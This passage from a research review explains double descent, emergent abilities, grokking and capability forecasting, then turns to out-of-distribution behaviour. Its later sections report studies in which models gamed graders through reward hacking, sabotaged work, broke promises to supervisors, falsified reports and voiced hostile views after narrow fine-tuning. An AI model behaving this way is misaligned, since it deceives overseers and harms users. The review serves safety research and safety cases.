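1. The n examples determine the coefficients in only n of the p directions, and the smallest solution is zero in all the others. On average n random directions capture a share n/p of ‖β‖², the sum of the squared true coefficients. The missing part is a bias term, ‖β‖²(1−n/p).
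2. The noise now contributes σ² times the sum of the n diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, each of which averages 1/(p−n−1). The variance is therefore σ²n/(p−n−1).

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves that these formulas are exact for p up to n−2 and from n+2 onwards. In between, the expected error is infinite. The table uses n = 100, σ² = 1 and ‖β‖² = 4.

| Parameters p | Variance | Bias term | Total |
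|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 110 | 11.11 | 0.36 | 11.47 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 3.60 | 3.71 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 4, so near the peak the trained model is much worse than that. With p = n, exactly one set of coefficients fits the examples, and some of those coefficients usually have to be very large to fit the noise. With many more parameters than examples, the noise can be fitted by small contributions from many coefficients.

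This model reproduces the peak and the second fall, but it does not by itself make the largest model best. Past the peak, the error is lowest at about 200 parameters, then rises slowly towards 4 as the bias term grows. It stays well above the 1.02 reached with 50 parameters. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that when the features are isotropic and the model includes all the relevant ones, the error is always lowest with fewer parameters than examples.

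The largest model has the lowest error only if the features are related to the answer in some other way. In one of Hastie and colleagues' examples, every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden factors. Each added feature gives more information about those factors, and past the peak the error keeps falling as the model grows. Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider a case with 100 relevant features and 40 examples, in which the model uses a random selection of the features. With all 100, the expected error is about 0.67, while no model with fewer parameters than examples gets below 1.04. But if the person building the model knows which features matter most and adds those first, the best model has at most 40 parameters.

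The formulas also show how more data can increase test error. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) keeps p at 1,000, with σ² = 0.01 and ‖β‖² = 1, and varies n. The error is 0.19 with 900 examples, 1.11 with 990 and 0.10 with 1,100. Adding 90 examples to the first 900 makes the model worse than always predicting zero. Near the threshold, only a small part of a new example lies in directions that earlier examples don't cover, and the model needs large coefficients on that part to fit the example's noise.

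### Forgotten sightings

Leo Breiman and David Freedman worked out half of this calculation in 1983, finding the error for the same Gaussian model but only for p up to n. The other half was also known before 2018. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the pattern to a 1989 experiment by Vallet and colleagues on artificial data. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved in a physics journal that the error falls on both sides of the peak in certain settings. In 2000 Robert Duin published curves from real data that look much like the famous double descent curves. Wilson, who explains the second fall through inductive bias, also calls double descent "hardly a modern deep learning phenomenon."

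Belkin and colleagues suggest that most people missed double descent because classical statistics usually used a small, fixed set of features, and because practitioners used regularization or stopped training early, both of which flatten the peak. Some methods have no peak. Loog and colleagues point to results in which linear support vector machines, a popular kind of classifier, improve steadily. A theory of double descent existed almost three decades before deep learning researchers took up the subject, but few of the people who taught the U-curve knew of it.

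### Benign, tempered and malign overfitting

A model past the peak still fits every wrong label in its training data. Theorists call this overfitting benign if the model's test error approaches the best achievable as the training set grows, tempered if the error settles at a worse level that is still better than guessing, and catastrophic if the model becomes useless.

Copying the label of the most similar training example is a simple case of tempered overfitting. If 20% of the labels in a two-category problem are wrong, this method fits the training data perfectly and mislabels about 20% of new examples, no matter how much training data there is. The linear model above is also tempered if p stays at twice n, because its variance then stays close to σ².

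For minimum-norm linear regression, Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when overfitting is benign. Roughly, the data must vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many others. The fit can then absorb the noise in the weak directions, where it hardly affects predictions. No comparable condition is known for realistic deep networks. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026), Kubo, Uda and Iida trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. In the largest, test loss rose while the network learned the wrong labels, then began to fall after about 7,000 passes through the data. The two smaller networks eventually fitted the wrong labels just as well, but their test loss never fell a second time.

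The second fall can also end too high to be useful. Diffusion models learn to remove noise that has been added to training images, and they generate new images by removing noise step by step. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small pictures of faces. Without regularization, test loss fell, rose and fell again, but levelled off above its first minimum. The usual bias towards well-behaved solutions was still present, but here it led the models towards reproducing their training images, which is why Urfin and colleagues call the overfitting malign.

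In a simplified theory of diffusion models, test error starts to rise when there are about as many parameters as training images, but it peaks only when the number of parameters matches the number of images times the number of noisy versions of each. Real diffusion models train on roughly 2,000 noisy versions per image, so reaching the peak would take an impractically large model, and an unregularized model gets worse as it grows. With early stopping, the largest models did best.

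### What remains unexplained

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an intuition for deep networks based on the linear case. At the threshold, effectively only one network fits the data, and forcing it to fit noise ruins it. Larger networks have many solutions, and training somehow finds a good one. Vardi (2022) reports in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that researchers believe training favours networks that are simple by some measure, but do not know what that measure is for ResNets and similar designs.

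*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) still describes the phenomenon as not well understood in full generality. Cheng and Spiegel trained networks on purely random labels, where the best strategy is to give each of the ten categories a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.30. Near the threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.66, because they were confidently wrong. When the predictions of many networks, sampled by adding noise during training, were averaged, the loss was 2.30. Much of the peak therefore seems to come from relying on one fitted network when many others fit about as well.

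Researchers also disagree about why double descent happens during training. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute it to effective complexity, which grows as training continues. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) instead attributes it to several U-shaped curves that overlap in time, and finds double descent even in models with too few parameters to fit their data.

Researchers also dispute whether parameter count belongs on the horizontal axis. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cautions that it may be a poor measure of complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a trained network effectively uses on test data, and finds that this number falls as networks grow past the threshold. If so, the largest networks are in a sense simpler, and test error may still follow something like the U-curve when plotted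 against a better measure of complexity. But this measure, like the compression bounds and effective model complexity, can be computed only after training, so it cannot forecast the result. Nakkiran and colleagues also admit that they do not fully understand what determines the width of the critical region around the threshold.

### No theorem was refuted

The failed prediction was that test error keeps rising once a model is large enough to overfit, but no theorem implied this. The bias-variance formula is an identity, so it holds at every point of the double descent curve, and it does not require variance to keep growing with the number of parameters. Breiman and Freedman had correctly calculated that variance in the linear model grows until the number of parameters p reaches the number of training examples n. The mistake was to assume that this trend continued beyond the range of their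 calculation.

The bounds did not imply it either. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2024) sets out the usual reasoning. By a standard inequality, the largest difference between training error and true error over a class of functions is, on average, at most 4√(V ln(n+1)/n), where V is the VC dimension. This limit rises with V, so a cautious designer keeps V small. But here too, a rising limit does not mean that the error itself rises.

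The inequality also stops being informative at small values of V. With 10,000 examples, the limit passes 100% once V reaches 68, which means about 67 features for a linear two-category classifier. The peak for handwritten digits came at 10,000 features. The inequality therefore allowed any error rate over almost the entire range where the U-curve was supposed to hold, and everywhere beyond it. The U-curve was a rule of thumb based on the bounds and on experience with small models. It often works below the threshold, and people respected it partly because it was printed alongside the theorems.

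OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of Nakkiran and colleagues' work, concludes that neither the statisticians' rule nor the practitioners' "bigger is better" always holds.

### Safety claims about untested points

Safety arguments often have to cover cases that nobody tested. A developer might measure the rate of some harmful error in a small model and a large one, find both rates acceptable, and conclude that a medium-sized model is acceptable too. This assumes that the rate doesn't rise far above both results at sizes in between. In the linear example, tests at 50 and 200 parameters give errors of 1.02 and 3.01. Linear interpolation between them gives an error of about 1.8 at 110 parameters, but the actual error there is 11.47.

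Belkin and colleagues warn that the peak in test error is narrow, so experiments can skip over it and give the false impression that a larger network is always better. Training on more data or for longer can also make a model worse, so a developer who retrains an approved model in either way cannot assume that the new version is at least as good.

Steady improvement on one measure also does not show that another measure improves steadily. ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels showed no peak in ordinary test error. But when Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks to withstand deliberately misleading images, again with correct labels, the error on such images had a prominent peak. Error on misleading images is often more important for safety than ordinary test error.

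This peak is probably not a great danger for the largest language models. It requires a model that only just fits its training data, and developers usually stop the main phase of training well before that point. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, stopping training at the best moment usually removed the peak, though not for ResNets on CIFAR-100. Later training that repeats a few thousand examples many times may bring a model closer to that point.

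A safety case that relies on values between tested points needs evidence for those values, whatever might cause a peak between them. That evidence could be a proof that the quantity moves in only one direction or a proved limit on how fast it can change. Closely spaced tests help only if any peak is wider than the spacing, which is hard to show when nobody knows what sets the width. Developers can avoid guessing from other sizes by testing the exact model that will go into use. They can also choose training methods that make a peak less likely. Hastie and colleagues proved that a well-tuned penalty on large coefficients removes the peak in linear regression, but nobody has proved the same for deep networks.

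## Abilities that appear abruptly as models grow

Double descent concerns a model's average error. Developers of language models also need to know whether a model can do particular things, such as add three-digit numbers or write a working program. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, when their scores suddenly rose much higher.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted such an ability. They measured scale by number of parameters and by training compute, counted in arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOPs).

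One example is arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The smaller versions scored close to zero on simple sums, but performance jumped in the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOPs to train. Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its full size of 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. But Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design, did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

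The same ability can appear at different scales in different models. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter model were near chance, a version of PaLM with only 62 billion parameters did better, perhaps because its training data was better.

Learning theory had not ruled out such jumps, because generalization bounds concern only average error. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that link a model's prediction error to its size, data or computing power, also concern only the average. This average can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly. Suppose the answers to three-digit sums make up one in a million tokens of ordinary text. A model that goes from guessing these answers to knowing them lowers its average loss by only a few millionths of a unit, too little to notice on a graph.

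### Jumps that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long, that the model gets each token right with probability p, and that errors on different tokens are independent. If only a perfect answer earns credit, accuracy is about p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For an answer of 20 tokens:

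| Accuracy per token | Perfect answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

A model's performance improves steadily when measured by the number of wrong tokens, but the number of perfect answers stays almost flat and then rises steeply. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. At 70% accuracy per token, a model gives a perfect answer about once in 1,250 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test with 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but their formula reproduces the shape of the published curves.

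"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy jumped as the models grew, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at published results for BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed for it appeared under two of the 39 scoring rules. One rule gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. They rescored some of the multiple-choice tasks for LaMDA, a Google model, with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the squared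 distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

The researchers also produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. Measured by average error, small networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs improved smoothly with size. When the researchers instead counted the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying a whole series correctly.

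These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, and probably did for GPT-3's arithmetic. They do not show that every jump arises this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have other abilities that are truly emergent. Wei and colleagues had already found six tasks on which the loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance, but they could not use the loss to predict when accuracy would rise.

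### Jumps that survive a smooth score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 language models on the same body of text and compared their test scores with their pretraining loss, the average prediction error in the main phase of training. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These included MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all followed the same curve of score against loss.

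On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they measured the probability that a model gave to the right option. The Brier score improved before the threshold but got no better than 0.75, which a model can achieve on four-option questions by giving each option 25%. The models had learned only to spread their guesses evenly. A smoothly improving Brier score is therefore weak evidence that an ability is growing.

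*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports similar thresholds in models that learned to recall sequences. Larger models acquired the abilities after fewer training examples, but nearly all acquired them at about the same loss.

A loss threshold can be found, though, only after a model has crossed it. The value also depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so a threshold of 2.2 does not apply to a model trained on other data. Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict all the abilities of models with lower loss.

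Abrupt jumps in ability also depend partly on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They repeated the training hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the examples. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The groups remained distinct when they measured loss instead of accuracy. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

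Some language models behave the same way. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and output layer of a half-billion-parameter model to random values, then retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, some copies scored near 0% on MMLU because they failed to answer in the required format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. All copies of a model three times as large did about as well as guessing or better.

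In the addition experiments, some runs succeeded at model sizes much smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded. So even if a developer trains one model and finds that it lacks an ability, another model of the same size trained with a different random seed might have it. Nobody has repeated the full training of a large model often enough to know how common this is.

Finally, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that in many practical and policy settings people care about a discontinuous measure rather than a smooth one. A program with one wrong token may not run, and an attacker who needs 20 steps to break into a network may gain nothing from completing 18. If the 20 tokens in the table are steps in an attack, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 12% to 82%. Attackers who can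 retry can succeed with less reliable steps. At 12% per attempt, 20 independent attempts give a 93% chance of at least one success.

Defenders can still use the metric objection to decide what to measure. A model can become more reliable at the individual steps of an attack well before any complete attack succeeds, so tracking that reliability may give a warning that counting successful attacks would not.

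### Grokking

An ability can also appear suddenly while a single model trains. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small datasets generated by simple algorithms. The networks fitted their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, their performance on new examples became perfect. The less data the networks had, the more training this took. Power and colleagues named the effect grokking.

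Like the random-label experiment, grokking shows the limits of bounds that use only the size of the network, the number of training examples and the training error. These quantities barely change while test accuracy jumps, so such a bound cannot distinguish a network that performs at chance on new examples from one that generalizes.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains the delay in grokking by the overall size of the network's weights. Plotted against this size, training loss is L-shaped, high for small weights and low for all larger ones, while test loss is U-shaped, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can quickly fit its training data, but it generalizes only once its weights have slowly shrunk to the middle range. Using this account, Liu and colleagues induced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic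 data. These experiments support the account more strongly than a fit to past results would.

Grokking, like double descent, also occurs outside neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and Gaussian processes.

Large language models usually do not overfit their training text as a whole. But Du and colleagues suggest that a model may already fit some patterns in the text, such as addition, while still underfitting the rest, so something like grokking could contribute to emergent abilities. A safety test run halfway through training may therefore miss an ability that appears later.

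*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, suggests that researchers who monitor a network's internals could detect an ability sooner than behavioural tests would, if the mechanism behind it forms before the ability shows in behaviour. They would have to know which mechanism to look for.

### Forecasting task scores from smaller models

Forecasts work best when small models can already do part of the task. Before GPT-4's release, OpenAI predicted its average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of its compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) recounts this forecast and adds that performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale, even though the average improved smoothly.

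Performance on individual tasks often does not follow such a regular trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple trend on only 18 (39%). On the others, it got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated widely, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

Small changes in the set-up could also change the trend. Results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used some of the same training data. Measuring loss on different text could reverse which of two training sets looked better. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may make forecasts more reliable.

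Some newer methods do better on average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. But as with the measures of generalization, a method with a low average error can still be far off on the one task that matters to a safety case.

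*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict many of the right steps. On tasks not used to design the measure, its ranking of 18 models correlated at 0.81 with their actual ranking, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss. In a separate test, the method forecast accuracy later in training, after up to 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

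The most important case for safety is also the hardest, when every existing model fails at a task. Snell and colleagues studied this case by fine-tuning models, or training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models, and this shift grows with the number of examples. They measured the shift for different amounts of data, then extrapolated back to the few examples that a user might put in a prompt.

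They tested the method on four standard tasks, using partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model to predict when 7- and 13-billion-parameter models would rise above chance. All four predictions fell within 0.1 units of the pretraining loss at which this happened. The method could look ahead by the following factors in training compute:

| Task | How far ahead the method worked |
|---|---|
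| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

None of these would have covered the eightfold increase in compute between GPT-3 and PaLM on Word in Context. An error of 0.1 units of loss can also matter a great deal. Snell and colleagues predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 would rise above chance on a hard programming test at a loss about 0.15 units below that of its largest version. They estimated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, up from 70 billion, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on.

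van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, look much further ahead by making the test easier. They reveal part of a worked solution to the model, or combine its predictions with those of a second model that can see the solution. With enough help, even weak models score above zero. The researchers fit one formula for how accuracy depends on both compute and the amount of help, then set the help to zero.

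Researchers used hints and models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%. A standard scaling law missed by 13 points, and still missed by 12 with results from models trained with up to a tenth of the target compute. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. A version of the method that reveals only parts of the solution beat the standard forecast in 17 of 19 comparisons.

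The good results depended on averaging several training runs at most sizes. For the series of models in the thousandfold experiment, the mean error was 3.3 points with several runs and 10.2 points with one run at each size. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that chance affects the outcome.

Both methods have mostly been tested on tasks that some model was already known to do. Snell and colleagues chose four tasks that larger models could already do. van Adrichem and colleagues excluded cases in which even the largest model scored zero, because the forecast would be trivial. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often the methods predict an ability that does not appear. They also cannot establish how reliable a forecast of "no ability" is, which a safety case would need.

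*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) presents a method for forecasting when an ability will appear during training. To test for false alarms, the researchers included 18 runs in which they prevented the ability from appearing, for example by removing the relevant data. The method raised no false alarms, but if the runs were independent, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. These runs provide no evidence about missed abilities, which are the more serious error for safety.

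### Arguing that the next model will lack an ability

A developer might argue that its next model will be safe because the current model cannot do serious harm, such as carrying out a 20-step attack on a computer network, and a somewhat larger model will also be unable to. The strength of this argument depends on the sense in which emergent abilities are unpredictable.

Researchers did not predict many of the abilities that appeared abruptly as models grew. They discovered them after training larger models. This reflects the forecasting methods of the time, and better methods can make such abilities more predictable.

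The claim that an ability is unpredictable in principle is much stronger, because it means that no measurement of smaller models could reveal the ability in advance. The hinted forecasts are evidence against this as a general rule, since they succeeded using models that scored near zero without help. Zhao and colleagues' results come closer to supporting it, because whether a particular run succeeds depends partly on chance. Even then, the probability of success might be predictable.

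Other abilities have been predictable only after a model has gained them. Once researchers know the loss at which an ability appeared in one model, they can estimate when another model trained on the same data will reach that loss. This method usually can't support an argument that the next model will lack a dangerous ability, because that model would usually be the first to have it.

A run of failures by the current model is weak evidence that the next model will fail too. Suppose the current model fails at the 20-step attack in all 100 independent trials. With 95% confidence, its true success rate is below about 3%. But if the steps are independent and equally difficult, a 3% success rate corresponds to 84% reliability per step. If the next model reaches 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. It would be better to measure single steps, forecast their reliability, and show that the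 forecast is well below the dangerous level.

The current model may also be more capable than its test results suggest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful ability. The 2026 edition adds that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. In experiments by Snell and colleagues, fine-tuning brought out abilities in models that had seemed to lack them. If attackers will be able to fine-tune the next model, a forecast needs to predict what it can do after fine-tuning rather than what it can do when only prompted.

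A careful forecast can still support the limited claim that a model trained in much the same way, with a few times more compute, will probably not reach a given score on a given task. The forecaster needs several training runs, solutions to the task, and a record of past forecasts, including those that were wrong. For dangerous tasks, writing down the solutions may be dangerous too.

No set of such forecasts supports the claim that the next model will have no dangerous abilities, because forecasters can cover only the abilities they think of. Wei and colleagues note that nobody is likely to know the full range of tasks a language model can do. When an ability is forecast to be close, developers have good reason to strengthen safeguards before training starts. They still have good reason to test the trained model even if the ability was forecast to be far away.

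## Training that changes behaviour far from the training data

A developer who can forecast its next model's capabilities still has to show how the model will behave. People will use it in situations that its training did not include. Generalization bounds do not cover those situations, because the bounds assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data.

### Equal test error, different behaviour

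Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall two well-known cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The first used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. In the second, a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognize which hospital took them.

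The coin agent and an agent that really looks for the coin do equally well on every level with the coin at the right. They therefore have the same training error and the same test error, and testing them on a million more such levels would not distinguish them. If the coin is at the left, however, the coin agent runs away from it, while the other agent collects it. A generalization bound can hold for both agents without capturing this difference. A bound based on file size might even give a better guarantee for the agent that ignores the coin, because "run right" is the shorter instruction.

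Theory can also bound the error rate after the inputs change, if we assume a limit on how much they change. If no input is more than K times as common in use as it was in training, each mistake occurs at most K times as often, so the error rate in use is at most K times the error rate under training conditions. If that rate was 2% and K is 5, the bound is 10%. But no finite K covers levels with the coin at the left, because they never occurred in training.

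Another option is to assume that 1% of inputs in use are of an entirely new kind and the rest are like the old ones. The error rate is then at most about 3%. This limit comes from treating the model as wrong on every new input, so it gives no information about how the model behaves on those inputs, which may be the ones a safety claim is about.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the fine-tuning data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained language models on programming answers containing security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to behave badly on general prompts. Some asserted that humans should be enslaved, gave malicious advice or acted deceptively. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was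 strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the training examples framed as educational. Neither group misbehaved in this way. The result for educational code suggests that insecure code alone does not cause the effect. One plausible explanation is that a model can fit unexplained insecure code by becoming more harmful in general, whereas a helpful assistant might well write insecure code for a lesson. But this explanation came after the results, and it does not follow from the bounds.

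This fine-tuning worked by the standards of learning theory. The training examples were programming tasks, and the models learned to write insecure code on new programming tasks too. A bound on how often they would fail to write insecure code on such tasks could be correct and tight even though the same models recommended enslaving people.

Reinforcement learning can produce a similar effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes a 2025 study in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in the company's real programming environments. The model learned reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), and then also cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged work. Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, diversifying safety training, and wording the training prompts so that the cheating counts as intended behaviour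 ("inoculation prompting"). Inoculation prompting resembles the educational framing in the insecure-code experiments.

Narrow training does not always have broad effects. As its title indicates, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* concerns models that cheat without the severe misbehaviour. A developer therefore cannot assume either result when training a model on a narrow task.

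### A trait passed on through numbers

Reviewers could have noticed something wrong with the insecure-code dataset by reading it, but reading the data would not have helped with subliminal learning, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported and named in 2025.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers prompt one model, the teacher, to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the teacher's output, which does not mention cats. The student sometimes acquires the obsession anyway, and can answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another group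 found it in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

Alongside their experiments, Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that assumes the teacher and the student start from identical parameters. A simplified version follows.

1. The teacher takes one small training step that reduces some loss L, which could measure how little it likes cats. Call the resulting change in its parameters Δ.
2. Choose any input, and let J be the table of how fast each output changes with each parameter. Because the step is small, the teacher's outputs on this input change by about JΔ.
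3. The student starts from the original parameters and takes a small step to bring its outputs on this input closer to the teacher's. If it minimizes the squared difference, its step is a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ.
4. The dot product of the two steps is a positive multiple of ‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. So the student never moves against the teacher's direction. Unless JΔ is zero, it moves partly in that direction, and a small enough step reduces L.

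The input does not have to be related to L, which is why training on number sequences can give the student a preference for cats. If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different J, and the dot product can be negative.

Guarantees about behaviour far from the training data are rare, and this one is weak. It covers only a single small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many, and it doesn't specify how large the effect will be. The simplified version also assumes that the student matches the teacher's exact outputs and that the teacher's parameters have changed. The cat experiments met neither assumption, because the student saw only sampled numbers and the teacher's obsession came from a prompt.

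The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests a rival explanation, that the effect depends on LoRA. This method reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones. The argument above also applies to ordinary fine-tuning, so if the effect does depend on LoRA, the theorem remains true but leaves out whatever makes the effect large enough to notice. The explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

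### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader usually scores the model's attempts. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues call the second behaviour reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, like the two coin agents.

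To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, changed what the model believed about its grader. They wrote thousands of fictional memos, news articles and academic papers and fine-tuned two copies of the same model on them. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded one coding style and users preferred the alternative, while the second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The grader gap is how much more often the first copy uses that style than the second. The documents had to contrast the grader's preference with someone else's, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may reasonably infer that users like it too.

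The researchers first tried the method on models they had each trained to please one party, which was users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to successive checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

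They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its task then turned out to be impossible without it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise, depending on what the documents said about the grader. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
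| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A developer who tested only models that expected a reward for honesty would have seen the rate of broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and concluded that training was making the model more honest. Højmark and colleagues' shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

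The trend comes from one training run, and the checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, so it is weaker evidence than the original study, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this result.

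Training a model to cheat had a larger effect in one case. Redwood Research, another safety organization, trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack. That version's grader gap for one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. A reward-hacking version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

### Theories of how traits spread

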